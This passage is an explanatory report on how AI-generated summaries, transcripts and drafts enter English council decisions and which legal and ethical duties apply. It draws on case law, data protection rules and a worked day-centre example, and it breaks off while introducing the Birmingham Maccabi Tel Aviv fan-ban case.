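# Checking that AI-assisted material used in council decisions is lawful and ethical

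## How does AI-generated material get into a council decision?

Councils in England run or pay for social care, housing, planning, waste collection and other services. Since about 2023, many of them have used artificial intelligence (AI) to help produce the paperwork behind their decisions. The most common tools rely on language models, which generate text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing. Staff use them to transcribe interviews, summarise residents' replies to consultations, and draft reports and case notes. AI-assisted output means any text, summary, classification or recommendation that an AI system has wholly or partly produced and that a council uses in its work.

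Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, an error known as hallucination, and they can also leave things out or shift the emphasis. A council that relies on AI-generated material must still decide lawfully and treat people fairly. Its chances of catching a fault depend a good deal on where the material entered the decision process.

### How an English council decides

The full council, a meeting of all the councillors, is responsible for every decision. It gives most of the work to smaller groups of councillors or to officers, the paid staff, as the government's guide *Understand how your council works* explains. Usually, the full council agrees the budget and elects a leader, who appoints a cabinet, according to *How are decisions made?* from the Local Government Association (LGA), the councils' national membership body. Each cabinet member takes charge of an area such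 as housing or finance. In some areas, voters directly elect a mayor instead of a leader. Separate committees handle planning applications and licences, because the cabinet is not responsible for them.

Some councils have no cabinet and do all their business through committees. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026 requires them to move to a leader and cabinet, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local Government Reorganisation 2026*. There is an exception for councils that adopted or kept the committee system recently enough, by referendum or by their own resolution. They may keep it for now but must later review the choice, according to the law firm Geldards' *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026*.

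A delegated decision is one that an officer or committee takes under powers the council has formally passed to them. Cheshire West and Chester Council's *How Decisions are Made* notes that, for the great majority of functions, each council can choose whether councillors or officers decide. Each council writes its choice into its constitution. Officers usually make the decisions that matter a great deal to one household, such as a care package or permission for a loft conversion, without bringing them to a meeting.

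The cabinet's larger decisions, known as "key decisions", get more publicity. Broadly, these involve significant spending or savings, or significantly affect two or more wards. The council must give at least 28 clear days' notice of a key decision, and St Helens Council's *How decisions are made in the council* adds that the notice has to name the decision-maker and the documents they will consider. Meeting papers come out at least five working days before the meeting, so an outsider may have about a week to find a mistake in them.

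The most important of those papers is the officer report, the written advice on which councillors or a senior officer decide. The LGA advises councillors to expect it to include the intended outcome in plain terms, the legal, financial and operational implications, the realistic alternatives with their costs and risks, and the reasons for recommending one of them. Councillors may reject the recommendation, though they should be clear about why. Few of them will have read the underlying evidence. In practice, most of what they know about the matter comes from the report, so a false statement in it will become part of the basis for the decision unless somebody corrects it first.

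### One report, from evidence to minutes

Suppose a council is considering whether to close a day centre for older people, and an officer in adult social care has to write the report for cabinet.

She starts by looking up council policy, past decisions about the centre and what its users need. Some councils have given staff an AI tool that searches the policy manuals. One officer told Fenning (2026), in the University of Birmingham review *AI in Local Government*, that staff liked it because ordinary search often failed unless they used the right word. AI can search case files too. In November 2026 the government issued its first guidance on AI in social care in England, which is non-statutory. *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (News Anyway, 2026) lists searching complex case histories among the uses the guidance covers. If the search misses a relevant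 policy, or a group of users with unusual needs, the finished report won't show the gap.

Next she interviews the centre's users and their carers. She can record the conversations and use a tool to transcribe and summarise them. Many councils do this with Microsoft Copilot, an add-on to office software they already have, or with Magic Notes, a social care product from the British company Beam. Swindon Borough Council tried Magic Notes in 184 frontline meetings and reported 63% less time spent on administration.

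The LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a pilot of Minute, a transcription tool built by the government's Incubator for AI (i.AI). Fifty-two councils applied in 2025, i.AI chose 25, and 22 took part, with over 400 users. Some users said Minute halved their note-taking time, but this was their own impression of an early version still under development. Staff used it in safeguarding reviews, legal case reviews, contract negotiations and committee meetings, and some used its planning template to write up other long meetings. Testing that template only on planning meetings would show little about how well it works for the others.

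Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, used an AI model to summarise consultation responses and cut the task from 18.5 officer hours to 16 minutes, Fenning reports. Using AI here is riskier than using it for the interviews, because the output is harder to check. Fenning observes that in the successful uses an officer can easily verify the output, for instance by reading the notes of a meeting she attended. She has no such memory of several hundred written replies, so to check the summary properly she must read them, or a decent sample, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

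When the officer starts drafting, Copilot can produce a first version from her notes. A few councils have also built assistants that review a draft business case against a list of what senior managers expect. The best one Fenning's interviewee had seen commented from the points of view of a director, an IT architect and a customer. Even if the officer then writes every word herself, the tool will have influenced which options and objections the board sees.

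Councils use AI to translate documents and to make Easy Read versions, which are simplified texts for people who find ordinary documents hard to follow. Swindon used to pay over £600 for an Easy Read document of five to ten pages and now pays 7 to 10 pence. Bad translations will lead some residents to misunderstand the consultation questions and the council to misunderstand their replies.

She might also buy some of the evidence, such as a demand forecast from a consultancy. Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report after misuse of AI left several errors in it. English councils buy reports too, and without a contract term requiring disclosure they may never learn which tools the consultants used. A council can also acquire AI without buying it, when a supplier adds it to software the council already runs. One officer told Fenning that it's "almost like you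 can't opt out."

Finally, the cabinet meets and somebody writes the minutes, perhaps from an AI draft. The minutes are the official account of the decision, so a mistake in them will mislead anyone who later wants to know why the council closed the centre.

Many decisions take a much shorter route. One of Fenning's interviewees described a duty worker who uses Copilot to record and summarise her calls to clients, then "just copies and paste into our client system". The interviewee meant this as praise, and it does save time. But the summary doesn't go through a committee or a published report before the next officer opens the file and takes it as fact.

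### How common is it?

The closest thing to a national figure comes from the LGA's *State of the Sector* (2025), though it is becoming dated. The LGA surveyed English councils between December 2024 and February 2025, and 95% of those that answered were using or exploring AI. Half of all respondents said they were at the beginning of adopting it. Among the councils using or exploring AI, 83% had generative AI, which produces text or images, and 84% had used AI in corporate functions such as meeting minutes, procurement and finance.

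The LGA received responses from 104 of 317 councils and warns against treating them as representative. The responses also combine two survey rounds. Of the 74 councils that answered the first round in early 2024, 58% updated their answers, so around 31 of the 104 responses are a year older than the rest.

A smaller survey from early 2025 gives a better idea of AI use in social care. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* reports that the County Councils Network asked 37 county and unitary authorities, and 85% said they had been using AI. Of those, 70% used it in adult social care, against 44% in the LGA's survey. The LGA's figure is probably lower because more than a third of its respondents were district councils, which do not run social care.

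Fenning's review is more recent, with research from October 2025 to February 2026, and it is better on what councils do with AI than on how many use it. He examined 101 published case studies and spoke to 35 people from 22 organisations. Generative AI was the largest category, with 30 cases. Only 62 of the case studies named a technology, and 14 of those named Copilot. Customer service was the most common function, with 20 cases, and social care had 17. Fenning acknowledges that councils and suppliers publish case studies about things that went well. Fewer than half of the case studies put a number on the benefit.

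All of these figures are counts of councils or projects. The number of officer reports that now contain AI-assisted text is unknown, but the share has probably grown since early 2025 because the tools are so widely available.

### Use the council does not know about

Official figures will also miss staff who use a public chatbot on their own initiative. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies between June and August 2025, with a particular interest in services for children with special educational needs. Participants described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting internal case notes into it. One said a single council accounted for "over a thousand users a month".

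That last figure is one person's account, and a count of users does not show what they typed. Not every such visit breaks the rules, either. Lyu and colleagues cite an LGA consultation in which only 3% of responding councils banned generative AI tools completely on council devices. Still, Fenning separately heard of staff uploading clients' personal data to language models without authorisation, so there seems to be enough evidence that the practice exists. People attributed it to a lack of training, the safe alternative not having arrived, and a council policy that was long, full of jargon and, in one participant's words, "buried somewhere".

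Pasting case notes into a public AI tool is primarily a data protection problem, but it also makes decisions harder to check. The tool's output goes into a report or case file looking like any other text, so a reviewer has no reason to treat it differently.

Approved tools also carry risks. A participant told Lyu and colleagues about a social worker who had Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. The participant said that if she hadn't read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

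### Informing a decision and making one

In that case the social worker still made the decision. An AI system informs a decision when a person makes it after seeing the system's output. The decision is automated when the output takes effect without anyone exercising judgement, and data protection law has separate rules for significant decisions of that kind. Nearly all the uses described so far inform decisions made by people.

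The line between informing a decision and making it can be hard to draw. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system* describes a prototype on trial at Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils. It sorts householder planning applications, summarises the key information and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, with the aim of cutting an average case from eight weeks to four. Formally, the tool only informs the decision, because a qualified officer must first review and approve every assessment. But the officer starts from the tool's assessment and has less time to disagree with it, and people tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. The value of the officer's approval therefore depends on what checks the officer makes before giving it.

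Councils do not always describe AI's role in their decisions clearly. One officer told Fenning that under the council's policy "AI doesn't inform any decisions", because humans verify everything. That cannot be right if staff there use AI summaries at all, since a summary still informs a decision after someone has verified it. The policy presumably means that AI does not make decisions, though the officer expected that to change for simple regulatory matters.

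### Four points at which someone can check

Assurance means gathering enough evidence to justify confidence that a system or its outputs meet a stated standard. It can happen at any stage. Monitoring is ongoing observation of a tool and its outputs while the tool is in use. After-the-fact review is any check after staff have used the output or the council has made the decision.

| When | What someone can check | Example |
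|---|---|---|
| Before the council adopts a tool | Whether the tool suits the job, and on what conditions staff may use it | Data protection and equality assessments; trials on test cases |
| Before anyone uses an output | Whether this summary, note or draft is accurate and complete | An officer compares a draft case note with the conversation |
| Before the decision takes effect | Whether the report is sound enough to act on | Advice from legal and finance officers; questions from councillors |
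| Afterwards | Whether the decision was faulty, and what the council can still put right | Complaints, audit, or judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful |

The first check can be slow. In the Minute pilot, which i.AI had planned to last six weeks, 14% of councils finished their internal assurance in under two weeks and 41% took more than a month. The councils were largely answering the same questions about the same tool, and the LGA concluded that they should have a national framework with standard templates.

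Minute's successor, Local Transcribe, shows how a developer can build in checks at more than one stage. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is building it, initially for housing officers, and *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) sets out the plans. An officer will have to review any AI-generated content before it reaches a case record. Automated evaluations will also run continuously, covering the accuracy of transcripts, the quality of summaries, and bias across protected characteristics such as sex and race. The ministry hopes these evaluations will let it move away from periodic manual reviews. As of July 2026 these were still plans, and the ministry expected a first release to a few councils later in the year and about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year.

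The four points can occur out of sequence for a single piece of text. A case note counts as used once it is in the file, so a check a month later is after-the-fact review. But the care decision that draws on the note may still be six months away, in which case the same check is early enough to inform it. The stages are more orderly for a cabinet report, and people outside the council can also examine the published papers.

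Councils say they do not know which of these checks they must carry out as a minimum. MHCLG heard from 60 of them at sessions on AI ethics in April 2026, and its *From engagement to delivery* (2026) records their complaint that there were no clear minimum expectations and a lot of guidance that was too general to use. The ministry is now paying the LGA to help produce an AI playbook for local government and a standard template that combines data protection, equality and other assessments for any AI tool. It planned workshops for August and September 2026 to find out whether a common baseline for all councils was possible.

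## What legal and ethical standards must the material meet?

Councils have no separate legal code for AI-assisted output. Their duties come from statutes and court rulings, most of which predate language models, and those duties apply however the council produced its papers. In a judicial review, the judge examines the decision, so a bad summary matters if it misled the people who decided or shows that nobody with authority actually made the decision. Ethical codes set a further standard, and material can fall below it without being unlawful.

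### Powers, and who may use them

A council has only the powers that legislation gives it. The Localism Act 2011 lets councils do almost anything an individual can do, but they cannot use it to avoid limits in other Acts. The relevant Act for the day centre is the Care Act 2014. A council does not have to keep any particular centre open, but it must continue to meet the eligible care needs of each person who used it. An AI draft that called day care "a discretionary service" would be only partly right, and the cabinet might conclude from it that the council could simply withdraw the help. Language models also invent statutes and cases, but a lawyer can catch these by looking them up.

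Whoever makes the decision must also have the legal power to make it. Under the Local Government Act 1972, a council can delegate its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, and the Local Government Act 2000 has similar rules for cabinets. Neither Act mentions software. Few councils would openly delegate a decision to an AI tool, so a breach is more likely when an authorised officer signs off a decision that the tool has in effect made.

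In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court quashed (set aside) the housing minister's refusal to let a company quarry farmland. He refused permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, so the agriculture minister had really made the decision. A court would probably reason the same way about an officer who always follows a tool's recommendation.

### Facts, reasoning and fairness

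Decision-makers must take account of everything the law makes relevant and ignore anything it makes irrelevant. They must also take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. The House of Lords set out this duty in 1976 in a dispute about schools in Tameside. A council can breach these duties by relying on a summary that leaves out a relevant point or includes a false one.

A false statement does not always make the decision unlawful. Since the Court of Appeal's ruling in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a claimant can challenge a decision for a mistake of fact if the true position is uncontentious and verifiable, the claimant did not cause the mistake, and the mistake played a material part in the reasoning. A hallucinated figure for spare places at a nearby centre could meet those conditions. "Residents were broadly supportive" is much harder to challenge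 on this ground, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as broad support.

A decision is irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it, or if the reasoning behind it is seriously flawed. Courts give councils wide discretion on the first ground. AI-assisted analysis is more likely to cause problems on the second. For example, a tool might sort consultation replies into themes and count the same reply under several of them, and the report might then present the totals as numbers of people.

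Irwin Mitchell's *Planning permission overturned for irrational reasoning and apparent bias* (2026) describes a recent case that a council lost because its decision was irrational and its reasons were inadequate. North Devon's planning committee had approved a house against its officer's advice. The judge found that the committee had not explained why it gave more weight to "the vitality of the village" than to the affordable housing policies the officer had relied on. The council had already lost an earlier permission for the same house because it gave inadequate reasons.

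The reasons given for a decision have to be the ones on which the committee acted, so a fluent paragraph written by a language model would not have helped North Devon. A clerk can use a tool to tidy a note of what members said, but if members never dealt with the officer's main point, any response to it that the tool adds will be invented. No general rule requires public bodies to give reasons for every decision, but cabinets must record theirs, and reasons need to be clear and deal with the main points in dispute.

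What fairness requires depends on the decision. If the council proposes to cut someone's care package, that person should normally know the main reasons and have a chance to answer them. They can't correct an AI-written case note that wrongly says their daughter visits every day if they never see it. The decision-maker must also be free of bias and the appearance of bias. This was a further ground in the North Devon case, because a senior councillor on the committee knew the applicants and had advised them on procedure.

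### When an officer report misleads councillors

Councillors rely so heavily on officer reports that the courts have a settled test for mistakes in them, which the Court of Appeal summarised in *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling BC* (2017). The council had given permission to replace a barn and a bungalow with four houses. Mr Mansell argued that the officer's report had misled the committee about planning policy and what the landowner could build without that permission.

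Courts ask whether, on a fair reading of the whole report, the officer materially misled the members on a matter bearing on their decision, and nobody corrected the error before they decided. An error is material if the decision "would or might have been different" without it. Claimants therefore do not have to prove that the vote would have gone the other way. But judges read reports "with reasonable benevolence", since officers write them for councillors with local knowledge, and they excuse minor errors.

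Lord Justice Lindblom said a report would fail if, for example, the officer made a significant error of fact (even inadvertently), misdirected members about what a policy means, or left out something on which members needed explicit advice. AI drafting could produce any of these faults, but omissions are the hardest to notice because everything on the page may be true. TLT's *Court flags misleading planning report* describes a report, apparently written without AI, that was materially misleading because the officer had left out two relevant local development plan policies.

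Not every omission makes the material unlawful. In a case reported in Estates Gazette's *R (Thurston Parish Council) v Mid Suffolk District Council*, the High Court accepted that deciding how much to include is part of a planning officer's expert job. Claims of this kind often fail. Local Government Lawyer reports that Somerset Council recently defeated one over its advice on an urban extension of up to 765 homes.

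But that deference depends on the officer having made a judgement. If a tool left out a policy the officer never knew existed, the council can hardly argue that she thought it unimportant. Showing that she trusted the tool in good faith wouldn't help either, because the test is whether members were misled.

*Mansell* is a planning case, and different legislation applies to reports on other subjects, but a cabinet that decides on a false account of the facts has the same problem whatever the subject. A delegated decision may not involve any councillors who could be misled. If the officer making it relies on a bad summary, a challenge would instead rest on the rules about relevant matters and mistakes of fact.

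### Adopting text that someone else wrote

In July 2026 the High Court decided *R (Davis) v Isle of Wight Council*, which did not involve AI but is a useful comparison. A planning officer privately sent her draft report on a solar and battery scheme to the developer. The developer's advisers returned comments and tracked changes, and she put some of them into the report. According to Solicitors Journal's *R (Davis) v Isle of Wight Council*, an objector found out through a freedom of information request after the council had granted permission. He argued that the exchange breached natural justice, the basic rules of fair procedure. He lost because he could show neither unfairness nor material prejudice. His long representations had influenced the final report, and he had spoken at the committee meeting.

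The judge, Tim Smith, then listed factors for future cases, which Ricketts quotes in full in *Draft planning committee reports*. The most important is that the officer must exercise independent judgement on whatever she receives. "Mere passive or unthinking acceptance" is not enough, and an officer who let the applicant write the report and accepted it without review would be "abdicating their professional responsibility entirely". Rejected suggestions are good evidence that she exercised her own judgement. It also helps if she formed her own view first, so that she asked the applicant "I propose to tackle it like this. What do you think?" rather than "How do you think I should tackle it?"

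He also ranked the comments an applicant might make, from least to most important: typing errors, inconsistencies within the report, factual errors that anyone can check against the application, extra material from public sources, opinions on particular issues, comments on how the officer weighs the arguments, and comments on the recommendation itself. Being more open about the help an officer received makes that help less likely to be unfair.

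Much of this applies to an officer working with a language model. She can form a view before writing the prompt, keep a record of what she rejected, and check most carefully where the tool has contributed to the evaluation or recommendation. In *Davis*, the draft sent to the developer did not contain the section weighing the arguments. Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court gives guidance on sharing draft Officer Reports in planning applications* (2026), written by the chambers that represented the council, notes that this section was therefore "demonstrably" the officer's own work. An officer in social care could achieve the same by writing her options and recommendation without the tool.

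The comparison fails in several places:

- **Taking sides.** The complaint in *Davis* was that one party had private access to the officer. A language model is not a party, so using one does not normally create that unfairness. The ruling that the private exchange was fair is therefore little help to a council defending an AI draft.
- **The planning system.** Planning deliberately puts the applicant at the centre and expects councils to work with applicants to solve problems. Birketts' *Define Fair* (2026) quotes the judge's description of the process as "asymmetric". Nothing in social care law gives a software supplier a similar role.
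- **Who wrote first.** The Isle of Wight officer had written a draft before the developer commented on it. Staff often ask an AI tool for the first draft, which is closer to the conduct the judge called abdication unless they then rework it properly.
- **Predictable bias.** A developer wants permission, so an officer knows which comments to distrust, and she can ring up and ask where a figure came from. A language model's errors could favour anybody, and if she asks it for a source it may invent one.

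*Davis* is also a single High Court decision on its own facts. It supports the need for independent judgement but does not settle how much AI drafting is too much. The judge decided that the marked-up draft was not a background paper that the council had to publish. A draft with AI changes probably would not count as one either, so residents may never see what the tool contributed. Ricketts adds that errors are a particular worry in delegated decisions because the council need not publish a report a week beforehand.

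### Consultation responses

A council that consults residents must do it properly. The standard comes from a 1985 case against Brent council, *ex parte Gunning*, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed it in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). As the UK Supreme Court's press summary sets out, there are four requirements, known as the Gunning principles:

1. The council must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
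2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
3. It must give them adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it finalises the proposal.

They apply even when the council did not have to consult, and a court can usually quash a decision that breaches them, according to the Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher. Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* notes that the Court of Appeal endorsed them in *Coughlan*, a case about closing a home for disabled people. That dispute was much like the one over the day centre.

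AI could cause problems at each stage of a consultation. If the officer generates a report recommending closure before the replies come in, the council will struggle to argue that the proposal was still formative. A consultation document drafted by an AI tool may explain the reasons poorly or leave out rejected options that fairness required the council to explain. A faulty Easy Read version can stop some people from responding intelligently, and if the council issues a corrected one late, those people have less time to respond than everyone else.

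The fourth principle matters most for AI summaries. Cabinet members do not have to read every reply themselves, and councils relied on officers' summaries long before they had language models, so using AI to summarise replies is not unlawful in itself. But the cabinet needs an accurate account of what people said, including points that only one person made. A tool that picks out the most common themes will tend to leave those out, and a single reply proposing a workable alternative may be more useful to the cabinet than 200 copies of a standard letter.

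### Equality, including bias in the tool

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires the cabinet to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty applies to the decision to close the centre for older people because age and disability are both protected characteristics.

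The public sector equality duty also applies to the council's choice of tool. The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in Cardiff, and Edward Bridges argued that the force had never properly considered whether the software was less accurate for women and people from ethnic minorities. There was no evidence that this software was biased, and the lower court had found "an air of unreality" about the complaint.

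The appeal judges thought that this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists to stop a public body from inadvertently overlooking something it ought to consider, so the body must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know about the possible effects on people with protected characteristics. The force had not done so. Goulding (2021), in slides on the case, highlights the finding that the force had neither checked the software itself for unacceptable race or sex bias nor had it checked independently. The manufacturer's refusal to release information did not excuse the force, because the duty is non-delegable. In its order, the Court of Appeal declared that the force had breached the duty on both dates and was still breaching it.

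The force also argued that people checked every match. At least two people, including a police officer, had to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal held that this "human failsafe" did not meet the duty. The duty concerns the process a public body follows, and people also make mistakes. Councils often say that an officer checks every AI summary, but after *Bridges* they should not rely on that argument alone.

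The duty on a council depends on context and "does not require the impossible". A court would probably expect much less enquiry about a tool that tidies up minutes than about facial recognition in a public street. But a tool that summarises care assessments, or replies from disabled people, warrants proper enquiry into whether it works equally well for different groups.

Before deciding whether to close the centre, the council must exercise the equality duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". Once it has done so, it decides how much weight to give the equality effects, and it can still close the centre. A language model can produce an equality assessment that looks thorough, but the council has not performed the duty if nobody thinks about the contents.

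### Personal data and automated decisions

Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), a council must use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, for a stated purpose. It must collect no more data than it needs and keep that data accurate and secure. It must be able to show that it does all this, and if the risks are likely to be high, it must assess them beforehand. Health information is "special category" data and needs extra justification.

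Data protection duties apply to the material itself, even if no decision follows. An AI-written case note that gives someone the wrong diagnosis is inaccurate personal data from the moment it enters the file. Consultation replies can also be a problem because they can contain health information, as people sometimes describe their illnesses to explain their objections.

A council remains responsible when a supplier runs the tool. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report by the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026), makes this point. The report is about online advertising, but it applies existing law. It says organisations need evidence of how a supplier uses data and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO plans to produce a resource to help public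 bodies check cloud-based AI tools before buying them.

Stricter rules apply when no person is meaningfully involved in a decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They cover a decision about a person that has a legal or similarly significant effect and is "based solely on automated processing", meaning there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

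The old Article 22 broadly prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. An organisation can now make more of them, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the decision uses special category data, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or a contract. Decisions about adult social care nearly always use health information, so a council that automated them would have to meet this stricter test.

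The Act does not spell out what makes human involvement meaningful, although ministers can make regulations about it. The fullest account is in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can actually affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
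- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

This human review has to happen for every decision, before the organisation applies it to the person affected. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system or merely typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. Parliament used a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if a human had no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. That suggests the opportunity to intervene is not enough for a council.

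The guidance may still change. The ICO's consultation (2026) closed on 29 May, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the regulator will withdraw the older version once the new one is final. In mid-November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code that courts will have to take into account will follow, but Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that it will not take effect until 2027.

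The cabinet's vote on the day centre is not an automated decision, whatever software helped with the report. Each later decision about a user's care could be automated, and it is a significant decision about a person. If a social worker reads an AI summary, compares it with what she knows and makes up her own mind, she is meaningfully involved. If software proposes a weekly budget and an officer approves 40 of them an hour without opening the files, the decisions are probably solely automated, even if the council calls the software "decision support".

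The ICO found that many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A council cannot fix a lack of meaningful human involvement by offering a review on request. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* treats such a review as a safeguard for a decision already made, which does not change how the organisation made it.

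### Ethical standards

Everyone who holds public office in the UK, including councillors and council staff, should follow the Seven Principles of Public Life: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, first set them out in 1995. In 2020 it warned that AI posed a particular challenge to openness, accountability and objectivity. The principles apply to people, so an officer who puts her name to a dishonest report is responsible for it even if she used AI to write it.

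The Localism Act 2011 requires each council to have a code of conduct for its councillors that is consistent with the principles. These codes mostly cover personal behaviour, such as declaring interests, treating people with respect and keeping confidences. A councillor could well breach the code by pasting a confidential report into a public chatbot, but might not breach it by reading only a chatbot's summary of the meeting papers, even though that is poor preparation for a vote. Under the Act, a breach of the code does not by itself invalidate a decision.

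The government's Data and AI Ethics Framework guides people in the public sector who plan and run projects using data or AI. Its principles include transparency, accountability and fairness. It is more useful than a conduct code for judging a tool because it covers how a team designs and uses the technology. The framework is not legislation, so a council does not break the law merely by departing from it.

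Material can be lawful but still unethical. Suppose an AI draft attributes an invented quotation to a carer, but the point is minor and other respondents also made it. A court would probably excuse the error as immaterial, but the carer would be right to complain that the council had published words she never said. Similarly, mentioning AI analysis in the ninth paragraph of a privacy notice might satisfy data protection law, even though most residents still believe that an officer read their letters.

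Ethical considerations can also favour using AI. A council that can now afford Easy Read versions of all its consultations can include people it used to leave out. If it refused to produce them because the tool was imperfect, it would keep leaving those people out, which is also an ethical problem.

### The day centre worked through

In this invented example, 64 people use the centre and the council receives 412 consultation replies. The officer gives the replies to a language model, which produces a one-page summary stating that respondents "recognised the financial pressures" and that "a minority opposed closure". She copies the summary into her report with a few changes and recommends closing the centre.

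A colleague then reads all the replies. He finds that 290 people opposed closure, about 70% of the total. The summary leaves out a charity's offer to run the centre three days a week. Another 31 replies were handwritten letters, mostly from people who use the centre, and the scanner had turned them into unreadable text. The report also states that a nearby centre can take everyone. That centre has 20 places, and nobody can find the source of the claim.

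If the colleague finds these errors before the meeting, the officer can correct the report, and the errors need not make the cabinet's decision unlawful if it properly considers the corrected version. If he finds them afterwards, the decision is at serious risk of being unlawful. The report called a large majority a minority, and the vote might have been different without that mistake or the false claim about places. The cabinet could not conscientiously consider the charity's offer because it did not know about it. The council also lost the replies of the older and disabled people most affected, without having asked whether its process could read them.

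Now suppose the summary was accurate and complete, and the cabinet considered it carefully but still closed the centre. That could be lawful. But if the consultation page had promised that "officers will read every response" and the officers had read only the summary, the council would have misled its residents. It would have fallen short on honesty even if nobody could get the decision overturned.

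Most of the legal duties can be turned into questions that someone can check:

| Duty | Question a checker can answer | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory powers | Does the report correctly explain what the council still owes each user under the Care Act? | The Act; written advice from a council lawyer |
| Authorised decision-maker | Does this decision belong to the cabinet, and did the cabinet take it? | The constitution; the minutes |
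| Relevant matters | Does every factual claim have a source, and does the report include the charity's offer? | A source for each claim; the original replies |
| Rationality | Do the figures support the conclusions? | The calculations; the number of users and of free places |
| Fairness | Could users see the case for closure and answer it? | The consultation papers, with dates; records of meetings with users |
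| Reasons | Do the minutes explain why the cabinet rejected the main alternative? | The minutes, compared with a recording of the meeting |
| Consultation | Did all 412 replies reach the tool in readable form, and does the summary match them? | A log of replies; a person's reading of a sample and of every alternative proposal |
| Equality duty | Did anyone ask, before the decision, who would lose most and whether the tool works for their replies? | A dated equality assessment; test results; the supplier's answers |
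| Data protection | Had the council approved this tool for health information? | The data protection assessment; the contract; the privacy notice |
| Automated decisions | Does a social worker with authority to change it decide each user's new care plan? | Case records showing what she considered and changed |

### Duties that resist checking

Someone other than the author can nearly always answer the questions about powers, authority and factual accuracy. Several other duties are harder to check because they depend on what people were thinking. These include the duties to act "conscientiously" and "with an open mind", and to exercise the independent judgement that *Davis* requires. A log can show that an officer had the file open for 40 minutes, but not that she was thinking about it. Rejected suggestions and changed drafts are better evidence of thought, but an officer who agrees with a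 good summary after careful thought may leave no such evidence.

Rationality and fairness are hard to check for a different reason. A checker can find a wrong total, but it is legally up to the cabinet to decide how much weight to give a saving against 64 people's routines, so two cabinets could lawfully reach opposite decisions from the same accurate report. Fairness depends on the whole process, so a fault in one document may not matter if people had another chance to put their case.

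Records can only partly show whether a council has met the equality duty. Anyone can check whether an assessment exists and when it was written, but the judges in *Bridges* stressed that the duty is "not a question of ticking boxes". The council in the example can establish in an afternoon whether the 31 handwritten letters reached the cabinet, but a checker or judge can only infer from what cabinet members said and did whether they were still willing to be persuaded by them.

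## What has gone wrong, and how was it found?

Probably the fullest public account of AI-generated errors reaching an English council concerns a football match. In October 2025, Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group advised that no supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend its game at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, and some of the force's written evidence came from Microsoft Copilot, including a reference to a match that never took place. Inspectors and MPs have since examined the papers and the recordings of the meetings, so we know roughly what the group was told and when.

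### Who had the power to ban the fans

A safety advisory group brings together the council, the police and other bodies to discuss safety at an event. The council issues a football ground's safety certificate under the Safety of Sports Grounds Act 1975, and the group advises on its conditions. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, concludes that Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible for the ban. The Home Secretary gave the Commons a similar account in January (Hansard, 2026). The council made the decision on the group's advice, which was based on the police recommendation.

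In practice, the police had most of the influence. Sir Andy Cooke, the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, found in his letter *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that the force argued its case so emphatically that members had "little or no option" but to accept it. But the elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". The council was therefore responsible for a decision based on evidence it had neither gathered nor checked.

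### What the group heard, and when

The force had planned for Maccabi fans to attend. It changed its mind after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call, and the West Midlands officer who took part turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes, so the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

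In the table, the "gold" commander is the officer in overall charge of an operation, and the "silver" commander plans how to carry it out.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Accuracy of the police evidence |
|---|---|---|
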